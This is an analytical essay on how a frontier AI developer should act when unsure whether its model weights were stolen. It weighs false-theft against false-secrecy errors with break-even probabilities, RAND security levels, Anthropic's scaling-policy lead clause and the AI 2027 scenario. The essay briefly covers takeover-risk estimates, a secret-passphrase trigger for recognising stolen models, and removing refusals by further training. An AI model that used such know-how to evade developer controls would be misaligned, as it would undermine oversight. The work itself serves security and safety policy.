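# When an AI developer cannot tell whether its model was stolen: the cost of each wrong assumption

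## The two errors and how they are weighed

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train the most capable AI models of their time. They spend very large sums on each model and mostly sell access to it over the internet without handing over the model itself. A thief who copied the model would avoid that expense and escape the developer's control, and the developer might never learn of the theft. It would then go on deciding how fast to build the next model, and how long to test the present one, without knowing whether a rival already had a copy. The developer could assume a theft that did not happen or overlook one that did, and these mistakes do different damage. What it should assume therefore depends on how much damage each mistake would do as well as on how likely a theft is.

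### What a thief takes, and why the owner may notice nothing

The thief wants the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines weights as the parameters that represent the strength of the connections between the many simple units in a neural network. RAND, an American research institute, describes them as the learnable parameters that encode a model's core capabilities. Training adjusts these numbers repeatedly until the model performs well. Developers save the weights at intervals, and each saved version is called a checkpoint.

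A trained model's weights are stored in "what amounts to a single computer file", according to *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for government approval of frontier models. The paper calls access to this file functionally equivalent to having trained the model oneself, which is nearly right. Sella Nevo, who directs a research centre at RAND, discussed the costs in an interview with Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*. He cited training estimates of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, excluding talent and infrastructure. Running a finished language model usually cost under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). A thief would still need some chips, people who understand machine learning, and perhaps details of the model's internal layout, but Nevo thought these were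 minor compared with the work of producing the weights. The thief would also escape the developer's controls. The developer cannot monitor requests to a model that runs on someone else's machines, and a little further training can remove the refusals that the developer trained in.

Banerjee points out in *Why Steal Model Weights?* that weights reveal the model's architecture but little else about how the developer made it. A thief therefore gets the model but not necessarily the ability to build its successor. Banerjee adds, however, that an intruder who reached the weights has probably taken many of the developer's methods too.

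A thief who copies a model leaves the original file unchanged, and the developer's products keep running as before. The developer can learn of the theft only from traces of the intrusion or from what the thief does afterwards, and either may be absent.

On traces, Nevo's example is the SolarWinds intrusion, which began in 2019. The attackers, probably a group sponsored by Russia's foreign intelligence service, hid a way in inside the updates of a software company, SolarWinds, and 18,000 organisations downloaded it. From these they picked more than 200 targets, Microsoft and several US government departments among them. They had about 14 months of undetected access, during which they copied out emails, documents and certificates. Even afterwards, Nevo said, it was hard to know exactly what they had taken. (Weights are far larger than emails, which ought to make them harder to move unseen,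 so the case is a warning and no measure of the odds.)

Selling the stolen model would reveal the theft, but a state has good reasons not to sell it. Banerjee's post, hastily written by its own account, lists several: a state such as Russia lacks the chips to undercut the original developer on price, and exposure would harm it diplomatically. The developer could also recognise its own model, for instance by training in a hidden response to a secret passphrase and later typing that passphrase into the suspect system. Using the model secretly is more valuable to the thief. If the developer has an unreleased model that speeds up AI research, the thief can run it inside its own laboratories to speed up its own research. The thief who most threatens the developer's position therefore has the least reason to reveal the theft, whereas activists who wanted the weights to be free to all would reveal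 it by publishing them.

### The lead, and two ways of being wrong about it

A theft of this kind changes the developer's lead, meaning the time a rival would need to reach the developer's present capability. For scale, 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* reports that China's best models score about as well across dozens of tests as American models did six and a half months earlier. This compares countries by test scores, so one company's lead over one rival may be longer or shorter. A developer with a strong unreleased model is also further ahead than its public products suggest.

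A developer can use its lead for safety work or delay instead of further capability gains. With a six-month lead, it can test for up to six months before the rival catches up. A rival that has the weights catches up about as soon as it can set up machines to run them, which cuts the lead over that rival to nearly zero. The lead may grow again later if the thief is slower to build the next model. The thief's gain depends on where it started. Nevo said in 2024 that stolen weights might put an attacker years ahead of where it would otherwise have been, but a rival only six months behind gains about six months of capability at the moment of theft.

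Rivals can also shorten the lead without stealing anything. Distillation, which trains one model on another's outputs, copies abilities without copying weights. According to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026), three US agencies accused six China-based firms of distilling American developers' models on a large scale. A rival's sudden improvement is therefore weak evidence that the weights were stolen. A developer can also be right that its weights are still secret and yet overestimate its lead.

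Leaving distillation aside, the possibilities form a table of four cells.

| | Developer believes the weights are secret | Developer believes a rival has them |
|---|---|---|
| **The weights are secret** | Correct: the lead is intact and the developer can spend it | False theft |
| **A rival holds the weights** | False secrecy | Correct: the developer can plan for a rival at its own level |

False secrecy leads a developer to slow down on the strength of a lead it no longer has. False theft leads it to race without need, or to stop protecting what is still secret. (A developer that relaxes its guard in this way makes a real theft easier, so the mistaken belief can come true.)

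### Belief and presumption

A woman comes home without her bank card. She thinks there is a 90% chance it is on her desk at work, but she blocks it anyway, because blocking it by mistake would mean waiting a few days for a new card, while leaving it active by mistake could let a stranger empty her account. She believes the card is safe, but until she knows, she acts on the presumption that a thief has it. This belief and this presumption don't contradict each other, and she will still look for the card on her desk in the morning.

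A developer's presumption can likewise differ from its belief, in either direction. Managers who think theft unlikely may still plan for it because wrongly presuming the model is secret would be ruinous. Others may think theft more likely than not and still presume secrecy because they think a needless race would be the more dangerous mistake.

A developer can set its research schedule as if its model had been stolen without concluding that it was. It still has reason to guard the weights and look for evidence of theft, but its staff may stop doing both if they begin to treat the assumption as a finding.

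A developer cannot cancel stolen weights the way a bank cancels a stolen card. Bengio and colleagues note that once a developer has released weights for public download, nobody can withdraw all the existing copies. A developer is no better placed to recall a copy from a foreign intelligence service. Blocking a card limits the losses from the theft, whereas a developer that presumes theft can change only its own conduct and its defences against the next attempt.

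### The break-even probability

How likely must theft be before it makes sense to act as if it had happened? Suppose a developer has finished a model and will have a six-month lead if the weights are still secret. It will spend those six months on safety work if it assumes they are secret, but will cut that work short and start on the next model immediately if it assumes they were stolen. The loss figures below are invented, and their units are meaningful only for comparing the two errors.

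The two errors should be compared by their regret, which is how much worse an action turns out than the best available action in the same situation. This leaves out the harm of the theft itself. Suppose the developer loses 100 from a theft whatever it does next, and loses a further 15 if it pauses after the theft instead of pressing on. The regret of false secrecy is then 15, not 115, because the developer would have lost the 100 under either presumption. People who argue that a developer must presume theft because theft would be catastrophic have often skipped this step. The size of the catastrophe matters to the presumption only to the extent that the developer's response would change it.

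Write $p$ for the probability that a rival holds the weights, so that $1-p$ is the probability that they are secret. A developer that presumes theft goes wrong only if the weights are secret. Its expected loss is

$$(1-p) \times C(\text{false theft}).$$

A developer that presumes secrecy goes wrong only if a rival has the weights, and its expected loss is

$$p \times C(\text{false secrecy}).$$

Presuming theft is the better choice when the first quantity is smaller than the second:

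$$(1-p) \times C(\text{false theft}) < p \times C(\text{false secrecy}).$$

Adding $p \times C(\text{false theft})$ to both sides gathers the $p$ terms on the right:

$$C(\text{false theft}) < p \times [C(\text{false theft}) + C(\text{false secrecy})].$$

Dividing by the bracket gives the rule. Presume theft when

$$p > \frac{C(\text{false theft})}{C(\text{false theft}) + C(\text{false secrecy})}.$$

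The fraction on the right is the break-even probability. Suppose the imaginary developer loses 30 from a needless race, because it goes ahead with a poorly tested model for no reason, and 15 from a misplaced pause. The break-even probability is then 30/45, or about 0.67, at which both presumptions have an expected loss of 10. If the developer puts the chance of theft at 0.6, presuming theft has an expected loss of 0.4 × 30 = 12, and presuming secrecy has an expected loss of 0.6 × 15 = 9. It should therefore keep presuming secrecy, even though it thinks its model was probably stolen.

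The advice reverses when the two losses are swapped. If wrongly presuming theft brings a loss of 15 and wrongly presuming secrecy a loss of 30, the break-even probability of theft is 15/45, or about 0.33. A developer that puts the chance of theft at 0.4 then faces an expected loss of 9 if it presumes theft and 12 if it presumes secrecy, so it should presume theft even though it thinks its model probably wasn't stolen.

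The break-even probability of theft depends only on the ratio of the two costs. If the costs are equal, it is one half, and only then should a developer simply act on whichever possibility it finds more likely. If wrongly assuming secrecy is ten times as costly as wrongly assuming theft, the break-even probability drops to 1/11, or about 0.09. Much of the disagreement over what to presume could therefore remain even if everyone agreed on how likely theft is.

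### What the rule takes for granted

The derivation lets the developer only rely fully on the lead or respond fully to a theft. Real developers can also shorten a pause without cancelling it, pay for an investigation before deciding, or look for a plan that does tolerably in both rows of the table. Some rules for choosing such a plan don't require a probability. In the reversed example, a third option with a loss of 5 in either case would beat both presumptions at every value of $p$ between one sixth and two thirds, so the break-even point at 0.33 would no longer matter.

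It also treats the two costs as known, although nobody has measured either. Rough limits may be enough, however. If each cost could be anywhere between 15 and 30, the break-even probability is between 0.33 and 0.67. A developer should then presume secrecy if it puts the chance of theft below 0.33 and presume theft if it puts the chance above 0.67, whatever the exact costs. If its estimate falls between these probabilities, better evidence about costs may be worth as much as better evidence about theft.

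The harm from each error also depends on who stole the model. Nevo separates the worry that a country will catch up from the worry that someone will use a model "to do something terrible", and he is more concerned about the second. A criminal group with a copy may be very dangerous even if it isn't competing to build the next model. In that case, pausing capability work might do the developer little extra harm, but failing to prepare for misuse might do a great deal of harm. A single figure for the harm from false secrecy has to average over these cases.

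Finally, the right action must depend on whether the model was stolen. In the example, the developer should continue if it was and pause for six months if it wasn't. One could argue that safety work is worth the six-month pause no matter who else has the model, and perhaps more so if a careless rival is running it. If so, the developer should pause either way, so a wrong assumption about theft would not lead to a wrong decision, and the probability of theft would not matter. That probability could still matter for other decisions, such as whether to warn a government, each of which has its own costs and break-even point.

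### What is publicly known about theft of weights

The public record is little help in estimating $p$. Bengio and colleagues report that, as of December 2025, there were no confirmed, publicly documented instances of weight theft. That would still be true if a developer had discovered a theft and kept it quiet, or if nobody had discovered it. How strongly the lack of documented cases counts as evidence against theft depends on the chance that someone would have noticed one by now. In the same passage, they mention other breaches at leading AI companies, including an infiltration of Microsoft's email systems, and cite research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most capable attackers.

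Several more breaches became public in the autumn of 2026. Researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian security firm, broke into OpenAI, according to CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model*. In October OpenAI found a recording device in a conference room and dismissed the engineer it held responsible. The company said it had no indications so far that he had accessed or taken model weights without authorisation, according to iDNES.cz's *Největší tma je pod svícnem* (2026, in Czech). Prosecutors charged him over the recording alone, and his lawyer stressed that they had not accused him of stealing trade secrets, according to Mint's *AI companies play cat-and-mouse with secret-stealing spies*.

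Later that month, a startup called Cathedral claimed that its AI agents had exploited flaws in business software that Anthropic used (Tangermann, 2026, *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours*). The intruders reached Anthropic's internal messages in under 12 hours, according to Lebanon24's *بعد فضيحة إنفيديا… من يحمي أسرار الذكاء الاصطناعي الأميركي؟*, an Arabic summary of an investigation by the news site Vox. In the same summary, a former OpenAI researcher says that such messages could reveal how a company trains its models even if the intruders never got the weights. In NDTV's *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years*, people familiar with OpenAI similarly complain that anyone with access to its code could see the technical details of many projects. Such leaks can shorten a developer's lead even if the weights stay secret.

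Alper words this more loosely than Bengio and colleagues, writing in *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, a Reuters story in French translation, that few cases, rather than none, are known of malicious actors stealing weights. The story reports that Ro Khanna, a member of the US Congress, asked five AI companies for data on every known attempt by China or other hostile actors to gain illegal access to their weights. The companies did not immediately respond to Reuters' requests for comment.

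None of the 2026 breaches described here is a confirmed theft of weights. On that evidence, the December 2025 statement still held in mid-November 2026, but this has not been confirmed for December 2026.

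## The view that a developer should rely on its lead until it has evidence of theft

On this view, a developer can act as if its weights were secret, and use part of its lead for safety work, until somebody finds evidence that a rival has a copy. The evidence needn't be proof, but it must be more than the possibility that a theft went unnoticed. Either an unexplained transfer of a very large file out of the company or a rival's model that responded to the developer's secret passphrase would be enough.

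The case for this view begins with the time that caution takes. If a developer tests a finished model for four months before starting on the next one, its rivals gain four months on it. A developer with a six-month lead would still be ahead after that, but one that was level with its rivals would fall behind. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition between the United States and China, predicts that a neck-and-neck race would push firms in both countries to release models without prudent safety measures, and that governments might avoid regulating for fear of falling behind. If that prediction is right (later evidence on racing bears on it), a lead gives a developer the time to be cautious.

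The other argument for this view is that a developer can never prove that nobody copied its weights, so it can always suspect a theft. If suspicion alone were enough to cancel a pause, no developer would ever pause, and a six-month lead would not improve safety.

Suspicion of theft also gives executives who want to start training the next model an excuse to do so. They can say that a foreign state probably has the current model, and nobody outside the company can show that they are wrong. Requiring evidence of theft removes this excuse. This is probably the most persuasive argument for the view, since it doesn't depend on theft being rare.

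This rule, however, depends on the developer being able to detect a theft. A developer with poor monitoring will see nothing suspicious whether or not its model has been stolen. Waiting for evidence is sound only if the probability of theft, given that none has been detected, stays below the break-even probability.

### Plans that budget the lead

Several people have tried to estimate how much time a leading developer would have and how it should use that time. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, links the time available for safety work to the political will behind it. (Misalignment is when AI systems pursue goals that their developers didn't intend.) Under Plan A, strong international cooperation allows about ten years. Under Plan B, the US government secures one to three years. Under Plan C, a leading company has only its own lead of two to nine months. Under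 Plan D, a small team works with limited computing power inside a mostly unconcerned company, and under Plan E, almost nobody works on the problem.

Greenblatt puts the risk of an AI takeover at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E, so he thinks a great deal is at stake when a developer moves from one plan to another. These figures are one researcher's judgement, and they don't isolate the value of extra time, because a world with ten years to spare would also have more cooperative governments.

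A mistaken belief about theft would matter most in Plan C, because the company's lead is its only source of time. A later, more detailed version of the plan assumes a lead of 1 to 12 months. The company keeps improving its AI systems until they could take over most safety research, then pauses and uses most of its lead, keeping a little in reserve. Pausing late lets the company get more safety work done each month, because capable AI systems can do much of it. But it also means the company pauses while holding its most valuable weights yet, when a thief would most want them.

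This version of Plan C does take theft into account. Suppose security is poor, and Chinese developers progress so slowly on their own that most of their gains come from leaked models and methods. The American leader would then lose almost nothing by slowing down early, because its rivals would have nothing new to steal while it stood still. It might sensibly go only as fast as China would have gone on its own.

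Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, also treats a lead as a safety buffer in his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024). He discusses theft at length and warns that a rival could eliminate the buffer by stealing the weights of an AI system able to do AI research.

Anthropic hopes for a much longer lead than Plan C allows. It argues that the US and its allies could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months over China if governments tightened controls on chip exports and disrupted large-scale distillation. Governments have yet to adopt these policies. The lead would also belong to countries, so one American company could not use it alone if another were a few weeks behind. Anthropic reports estimates, which it calls "necessarily uncertain", that American systems are now at least several months ahead of Chinese ones. These estimates are consistent with the figure of six and a half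 months from 80,000 Hours.

A lead that comes from chips would partly survive a theft. Anthropic cites an analysis in which Huawei, China's main designer of AI chips, produces 4% as much computing power as the American company Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. A thief with few chips could run the stolen model but might struggle to train a better one, so the developer could pull ahead again.

These ranges are wide enough that a company could overestimate its lead. If it believes it is six months ahead but is only one month ahead, a four-month pause will leave it behind even without a theft.

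### A six-month lead, month by month

A hypothetical developer has just finished a model and believes it is six months ahead of its rival. It plans to spend four of those months on safety work and then return to building more capable models. The figures are invented, although six months is close to current estimates. In this simplified example, the developer's capabilities do not improve during the four months of safety work, and the rival advances at its usual pace.

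If the weights are still secret, the developer is two months ahead when the pause ends. If a theft had already cut its lead to one month, the rival catches up after the first month of the pause, and the developer is three months behind by the end.

The developer would do better if it discovered the theft along the way. Suppose it returns to capability work the day it finds out and keeps pace with the rival from then on.

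| When the developer learns of the theft | Safety work completed | Position on returning to capability work |
|---|---|---|
| Before the pause begins | None | 1 month ahead |
| End of month 1 | 1 month | Level |
| End of month 2 | 2 months | 1 month behind |
| End of month 3 | 3 months | 2 months behind |
| End of month 4, or later | 4 months | 3 months behind |

For each month earlier that a warning of theft arrives, the developer loses one less month relative to the thief. A warning after the fourth month doesn't help, because the developer has already finished its pause. The SolarWinds attackers had about 14 months of undetected access, more than three times the length of the four-month pause.

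The pause explains only part of the developer's fall from a supposed six months ahead to three months behind. It sets the developer back four months whether or not its model was stolen, and the theft accounts for the other five. The regret of false secrecy therefore depends on whether losing four months is worse when the rival overtakes the developer during them. It probably is, if a developer that has fallen behind loses its influence over how the most capable models are built. But the developer also did four months of safety work during the pause, and can apply much of what it learned to its next model.

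The three-month figure also depends on how fast the thief can progress once it has the model. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), a detailed fictional forecast, supposes that China could speed up its research by nearly 50% by stealing an AI system, Agent-1. The forecast applies such percentages to improvements in algorithms, which it counts as about half of AI progress. If the other half continued as before, the thief's overall progress would be up to 25% faster. In the three months after it drew level, the thief would then make as much as 3.75 months of progress at its old pace, leaving the developer nearly four months behind.

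The gap could just as well be smaller. Anthropic says Chinese laboratories are close behind partly because they distil American models, and a developer that has stopped releasing better models gives them nothing better to distil. In the extreme case that Plan C allows for, the rival can hardly advance except by theft, so it reaches the developer's level and stays there. When the pause ends, the developer is level with the rival instead of three months behind.

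If the developer instead wrongly presumes a theft, it skips the safety work, starts on the next model and stays six months ahead. If it learns two months later that its weights were never stolen, it can begin the four-month pause then and still finish two months ahead. The mistake delays testing by two months, during which people may have been using an unsafe model, and leaves the developer with a more capable successor to test as well.

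Wrongly presuming theft may be harder to correct than it looks, because no search can prove that a theft didn't happen. A developer that makes this mistake may go on making it for years. A developer that wrongly relies on its lead can learn of its mistake from a single piece of evidence, which investigators can find in an afternoon, although the table shows that it may not learn in time.

### Anthropic's lead clause

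Anthropic has written a condition about its lead into its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks that it first issued in 2023. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the company used to promise to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put the required protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. This promise did not depend on what competitors were doing.

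In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew its earlier commitment on pausing development. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others continued without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal account of the change, an Anthropic employee concedes that outsiders could easily have read the old policy as a binding promise to pause alone, and that Anthropic was responsible for this impression. The employee adds that Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise its commitments if other developers weren't making similar ones.

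A narrower promise, in an appendix on competitors, replaced it. It applies when Anthropic has developed, or will imminently develop, a "highly capable" model and has "clear evidence that no other competitor will soon develop such a model". In that case, Anthropic will require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and will delay development and deployment as needed, "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". The wording is the same in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July.

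Under the new policy, Anthropic has a duty to delay only if it has a lead. Critics have described the policy as the end of any unilateral commitment to slow down, which is close to the truth, but the company can still delay without a lead. In April it added a sentence to make this explicit, and explained that it had always been free to pause whenever it thought a pause appropriate. The July version includes a promise to "strongly consider" pausing even in cases that the appendix doesn't cover.

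Under false secrecy, Anthropic believes it has a significant lead, so the promise still binds it to delay while a rival runs the same model. The promise contains no test of whether the lead is real. Under false theft, Anthropic stops believing in its lead and the duty to delay lapses at once, even though the actual lead hasn't changed. Anthropic could still choose to delay, but the promise would no longer require it to, and its managers would think a rival had caught up.

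Another promise in the same appendix does not fill the gap. If Anthropic has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make a strong case for their safety, it must match their precautions and delay until it does. A state that was secretly running a stolen model would be very unlikely to supply that evidence. If Anthropic believed this kind of theft had happened, it would therefore be free of both duties to delay.

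If Anthropic's managers suspect theft but don't believe it happened, the effect depends on when the suspicion arises. Suppose they put the chance of theft at 20%. If they reach this estimate before the duty to delay has begun, they may decide that they lack clear evidence about their competitors, and the duty never begins. If they reach it a month into a delay, they still think it 80% likely that their lead is intact, and the duty continues. Under this wording, Anthropic needs good evidence of a lead before it must slow down, whereas the view in this section is that a developer should trust its lead until it has good evidence of theft. Anthropic acknowledges that it will often lack the information to tell which scenario applies and will have to use its "best judgment".

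(There is also a small puzzle in the word "develop". A thief doesn't develop the model it steals, so on a literal reading a theft might leave Anthropic's evidence about competitors untouched. The belief in a significant lead would still be gone.)

The promise doesn't mention theft, but other parts of the policy do. For the most capable models, Anthropic recommends that a developer show that stealing the weights wouldn't make even state-backed teams much more likely to cause a catastrophe. It expects this to require roughly SL4, the second-highest level on RAND's scale of protection for weights, which runs from amateur attackers (SL1) to the best-resourced states (SL5). The strong argument that Anthropic must produce during a delay follows these recommendations. Anthropic therefore has a reason to prolong the delay if it fears that someone could steal the weights, but it no longer has to continue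 the delay if it believes that someone already has.

By late 2026 this was no longer a remote question. Under the policy, a model counts as highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. The threshold is also met if AI systems have plausibly helped to double the pace of AI progress, or if Anthropic expects them to. METR, a nonprofit that assesses AI models, found it plausible in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), Anthropic announced in a stock market filing on 10 November that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected of future models. A day earlier, it had judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos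 5.2, did not meet the threshold.

Anthropic would also need evidence about every competitor, including American ones, so reasons unrelated to theft may keep the duty to delay from applying. The company may also be slow to recognise changes in the pace of development. UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold* reports that the company admitted in an earlier filing that it had not always noticed at once when its own development was speeding up. The article also reports that Anthropic was considering a further revision of the policy.

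### What Anthropic slowed in 2026

Anthropic slowed some of its work that autumn. In September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which made three proposals that he restates in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He proposes that companies give outside evaluators the access that employees have, that democratic governments and industry govern the pace of AI together, and that the United States seek coordination with China on safety while keeping its export controls. He wants to slow down without giving up the lead, and he still considers a full stop infeasible and undesirable, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build AI first.

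The measures that followed were short compared with the six-month example. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* reports that Anthropic postponed pre-training, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It also held back full internal use of one frontier model, paused general release of new ones, and adopted a 14-day wait before using any new frontier model to improve later models. Amodei recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days.

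If a rival already had the weights during these delays, a developer with a real lead of one month that stood completely still for six weeks would end less than two weeks behind. A wait of 14 days would leave it in front, and a wait of 60 to 90 days would put it one to two months behind. These are upper limits on how far it would fall behind a rival moving at its usual pace, because Anthropic's other research continued during the delays. Wrongly assuming that the weights are secret does serious harm when a developer pauses for most of the lead it thinks it has, and Anthropic's announced delays were much shorter than the pause in the example.

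Amodei said publicly that no safety or security incident, or "credible concern" that one had occurred, had prompted the postponement. Anthropic was therefore slowing down with no known reason to doubt its lead, as the view recommends. According to The Straits Times, the delay helped Anthropic reassign staff to monitoring and security work. It also helped the company track down more than 18,000 security issues inside its own systems and repair them. Those repairs make a future theft harder. The issues were present before the repairs, though their number alone doesn't show whether any of them would have let an intruder reach the weights.

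Some critics doubt that a developer needs to be in front at all. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, reproduces a list of complaints in which Nathan Calvin attributes to Anthropic the remark that "you can't do safety from second place". Amodei's position is milder. He argues that when a company has good safety practices, others follow, because recruits, customers and journalists start to ask them for the same practices. In a footnote, he allows that this still works to some extent for a company that isn't leading, though less powerfully.

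In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi uses this concession to argue that a company that can raise standards from second or joint first place has less reason to race for the lead, and that its racing induces others to race too. The objection matters for a plan to use a lead for safety because the developer must first build that lead, which may leave everyone with less time.

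If a developer keeps much of its influence after falling behind, false secrecy does less harm than it appears to, because ending a pause three months behind is a smaller loss. This would hold best when the rival is an ordinary company. A state laboratory that runs a stolen model in secret doesn't compete for the same recruits or face scrutiny from the same journalists, so a well-behaved company could do little to improve the laboratory's conduct, whether the company was ahead or behind.

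### A theft that the developer notices

The story in *AI 2027* includes both a theft of weights and a decision about whether to slow down, so it may help test this view. The leading American developer, an invented company called OpenBrain, has models about six months ahead of those of the Chinese company DeepCent. By mid-2026, OpenBrain has reached SL3, a security level meant to stop top criminal groups and insiders but not determined states. Chinese intelligence agencies plan to steal the weights, a file of several terabytes on a highly secure server.

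In Kokotajlo and colleagues' scenario, the thieves expect to succeed perhaps only once, because OpenBrain will detect the theft and improve its security. China's leaders must therefore decide whether to steal Agent-1 now or wait for a better model and risk OpenBrain's defences becoming too strong.

In AI 2027, a scenario by Kokotajlo and colleagues, OpenBrain promptly detects the theft of its model early in 2027. In both endings, the people who later choose between slowing down and racing already know that China has taken a model. They may still choose badly, but they aren't relying on a lead that a hidden theft has removed. A developer that waited for evidence of theft before doubting its lead would have done well in this scenario, because the evidence arrived quickly.

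If the thieves instead expected to go unnoticed, they would have no reason to save their one attempt for a better model. They could copy Agent-1 in mid-2026 and return for its successor, while OpenBrain's managers kept planning around a six-month lead.

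## The view that a developer should act as if its weights had been taken

If a developer waits for signs of theft before it responds, a thief who leaves none can take the weights without prompting any response. Some people therefore argue that a developer should act as if a rival already has its weights until it has good reason to believe they are still secret.

The best-resourced states can probably get past AI developers' current defences, and a state that copied a model would want to keep the theft secret, so a developer that waits for evidence may never get any. If a theft has undermined its pause, the developer will not know, because from inside the company the pause will still appear to be working. A developer that presumes theft and shortens its pause at least knows how much of the pause it has given up.

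### What it would take to keep a state out

These defences are usually judged against five security levels set out by RAND (2024). RAND interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 ways of stealing weights, from cracking passwords to bribing staff and breaking in with guns. It then set minimum measures for each level, which include everything required at the levels below.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Some of the measures it adds |
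|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor login, a log of access to sensitive files |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | Weights kept only on servers, monitoring of copies, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and disloyal employees | Access to weights only through software that makes copying harder, two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers | Isolated storage, hardware that limits how fast data can leave, four independent layers |
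| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage on a completely separate network, supervised access for everyone, eight independent layers |

SL4 and SL5 differ mainly in how badly the attacker wants the model. SL4 should stop the kind of operation that a leading state can run more than 100 times a year. SL5 is meant to stop the handful of operations that such a state cares about most, which might involve up to about 1,000 specialists, years of work and a budget of up to $1 billion. In 2024 RAND's researchers judged that no developer could yet reach SL5, and that reaching it would probably require help from national security agencies.

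Developers seem to fall well short of that. Jeffrey Ladish, a former member of Anthropic's security team, guessed in a February 2024 talk that most were between SL2 and SL3 (Ladish, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*). A 2026 newsletter article, *Closing the AI Security Gap*, puts them at roughly SL3. Both are outsiders' judgements. The article also describes a reported breach in April 2026, when an unauthorised group used a contractor's access to reach Anthropic's Mythos Preview model. Using a model is much less serious than copying its weights, but the incident suggests that attackers can gain access through a developer's partners.

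Help may be years away. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) sets out 43 controls that are supposed to bring AI infrastructure to SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and its first version concentrates on buildings, hardware and staff because these take longest to prepare. Until then, a developer that attracts a top-priority operation can't count on its defences. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, likewise conclude that developers face state threats too great for any single company to handle. (Some of the authors work for firms that could profit from more spending on AI security, as the paper discloses.)

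The experts RAND consulted disagreed more than the scale suggests. Some thought SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top state. Even if a state can steal a model, it may not have done so. Ladish thinks advanced states can compromise almost any target, but that the expense forces them to choose. He expects them to choose AI companies, which is plausible but does not establish how likely an unnoticed theft is.

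### Calling theft likely and planning for it

Harris and Harris (2025) conclude in *America's Superintelligence Project*, a report from the American firm Gladstone AI, that all the leading American laboratories are "almost certainly CCP-penetrated", meaning that the Chinese Communist Party has gained some kind of access to them. They interviewed more than 100 specialists, including laboratory researchers and former state hackers. One researcher told them of a running joke at work that the company was "the leading Chinese AI lab". They also repeat a claim, collected from laboratory insiders between 2022 and early 2024, that states were regularly stealing the weights of leading models.

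The conclusion about penetration is easier to believe than the claim about weights. An intruder who can read a company's emails has penetrated it, but may have no access to the model. Harris and Harris say that public reports have since confirmed the insiders' concerns. They cite, among other cases, a phishing campaign against OpenAI employees, a former Google engineer who took trade secrets, and hackers who obtained a Microsoft cryptographic key. None of these three was a theft of weights. The insiders may know of thefts that never became public, but they are anonymous, so outsiders can't tell how many had direct knowledge and how many were repeating what they had heard.

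Harris and Harris add that until the laboratories are secure "there is no lead for us to lose". This goes too far, because a country whose lead comes from chips can rebuild it after a theft. According to 80,000 Hours, the United States has roughly 16 times as much AI computing power as China.

Others advise organisations to plan for an intrusion without estimating how likely one is. *FlipIt* (van Dijk, Juels and colleagues, 2012) quotes a senior official of the NSA, the American signals intelligence agency, as saying that the agency assumes parts of its systems are already compromised. She was describing a general working rule rather than a particular break-in. RAND similarly tells developers aiming for SL3 to assume that attackers have unexpected access or abilities.

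The two groups should respond differently to new evidence. If a thorough investigation of a laboratory found no trace of an intruder, Harris and Harris would have some reason to revise their estimate. The NSA official could accept the same finding and keep her rule, because it depends on what an undetected intruder could do as well as on how likely one is.

### Assume breach

Security engineers call this rule "assume breach". *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes a way of designing networks in which engineers "assume that an attacker is present in the environment".

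Older networks check people only when they enter, so anyone who gets in can reach everything. A zero trust network limits each person's access to what they need. It checks both the person and the device at every request, even when the request comes from inside the office.

An engineer who maintains an AI developer's website would have no access to the weights. A researcher could send questions to the model but couldn't read the weights file, so an intruder with the researcher's password couldn't read it either. The hardware limits in SL4 add another obstacle by slowing the transfer of a very large file out of the building. If the limit were one megabyte per second (an invented figure), two terabytes would take 23 days to transfer, which would give the security team some time to notice. Some of the experts RAND consulted thought such limits extremely useful and compatible with normal work,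 while others thought them ineffective and disruptive.

Engineers who assume a breach add barriers inside the system. They assume that an intruder is present, but not that the intruder has already taken everything, because then there would be little reason to add barriers.

Wrongly assuming a breach also does much less harm in security engineering than in a research schedule. Unneeded safeguards waste money and cause some inconvenience, whereas needlessly cutting safety work may put a more dangerous model on the market. The success of "assume breach" in security is therefore weak support for presuming theft when deciding how long to pause.

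### A game in which nobody sees the theft

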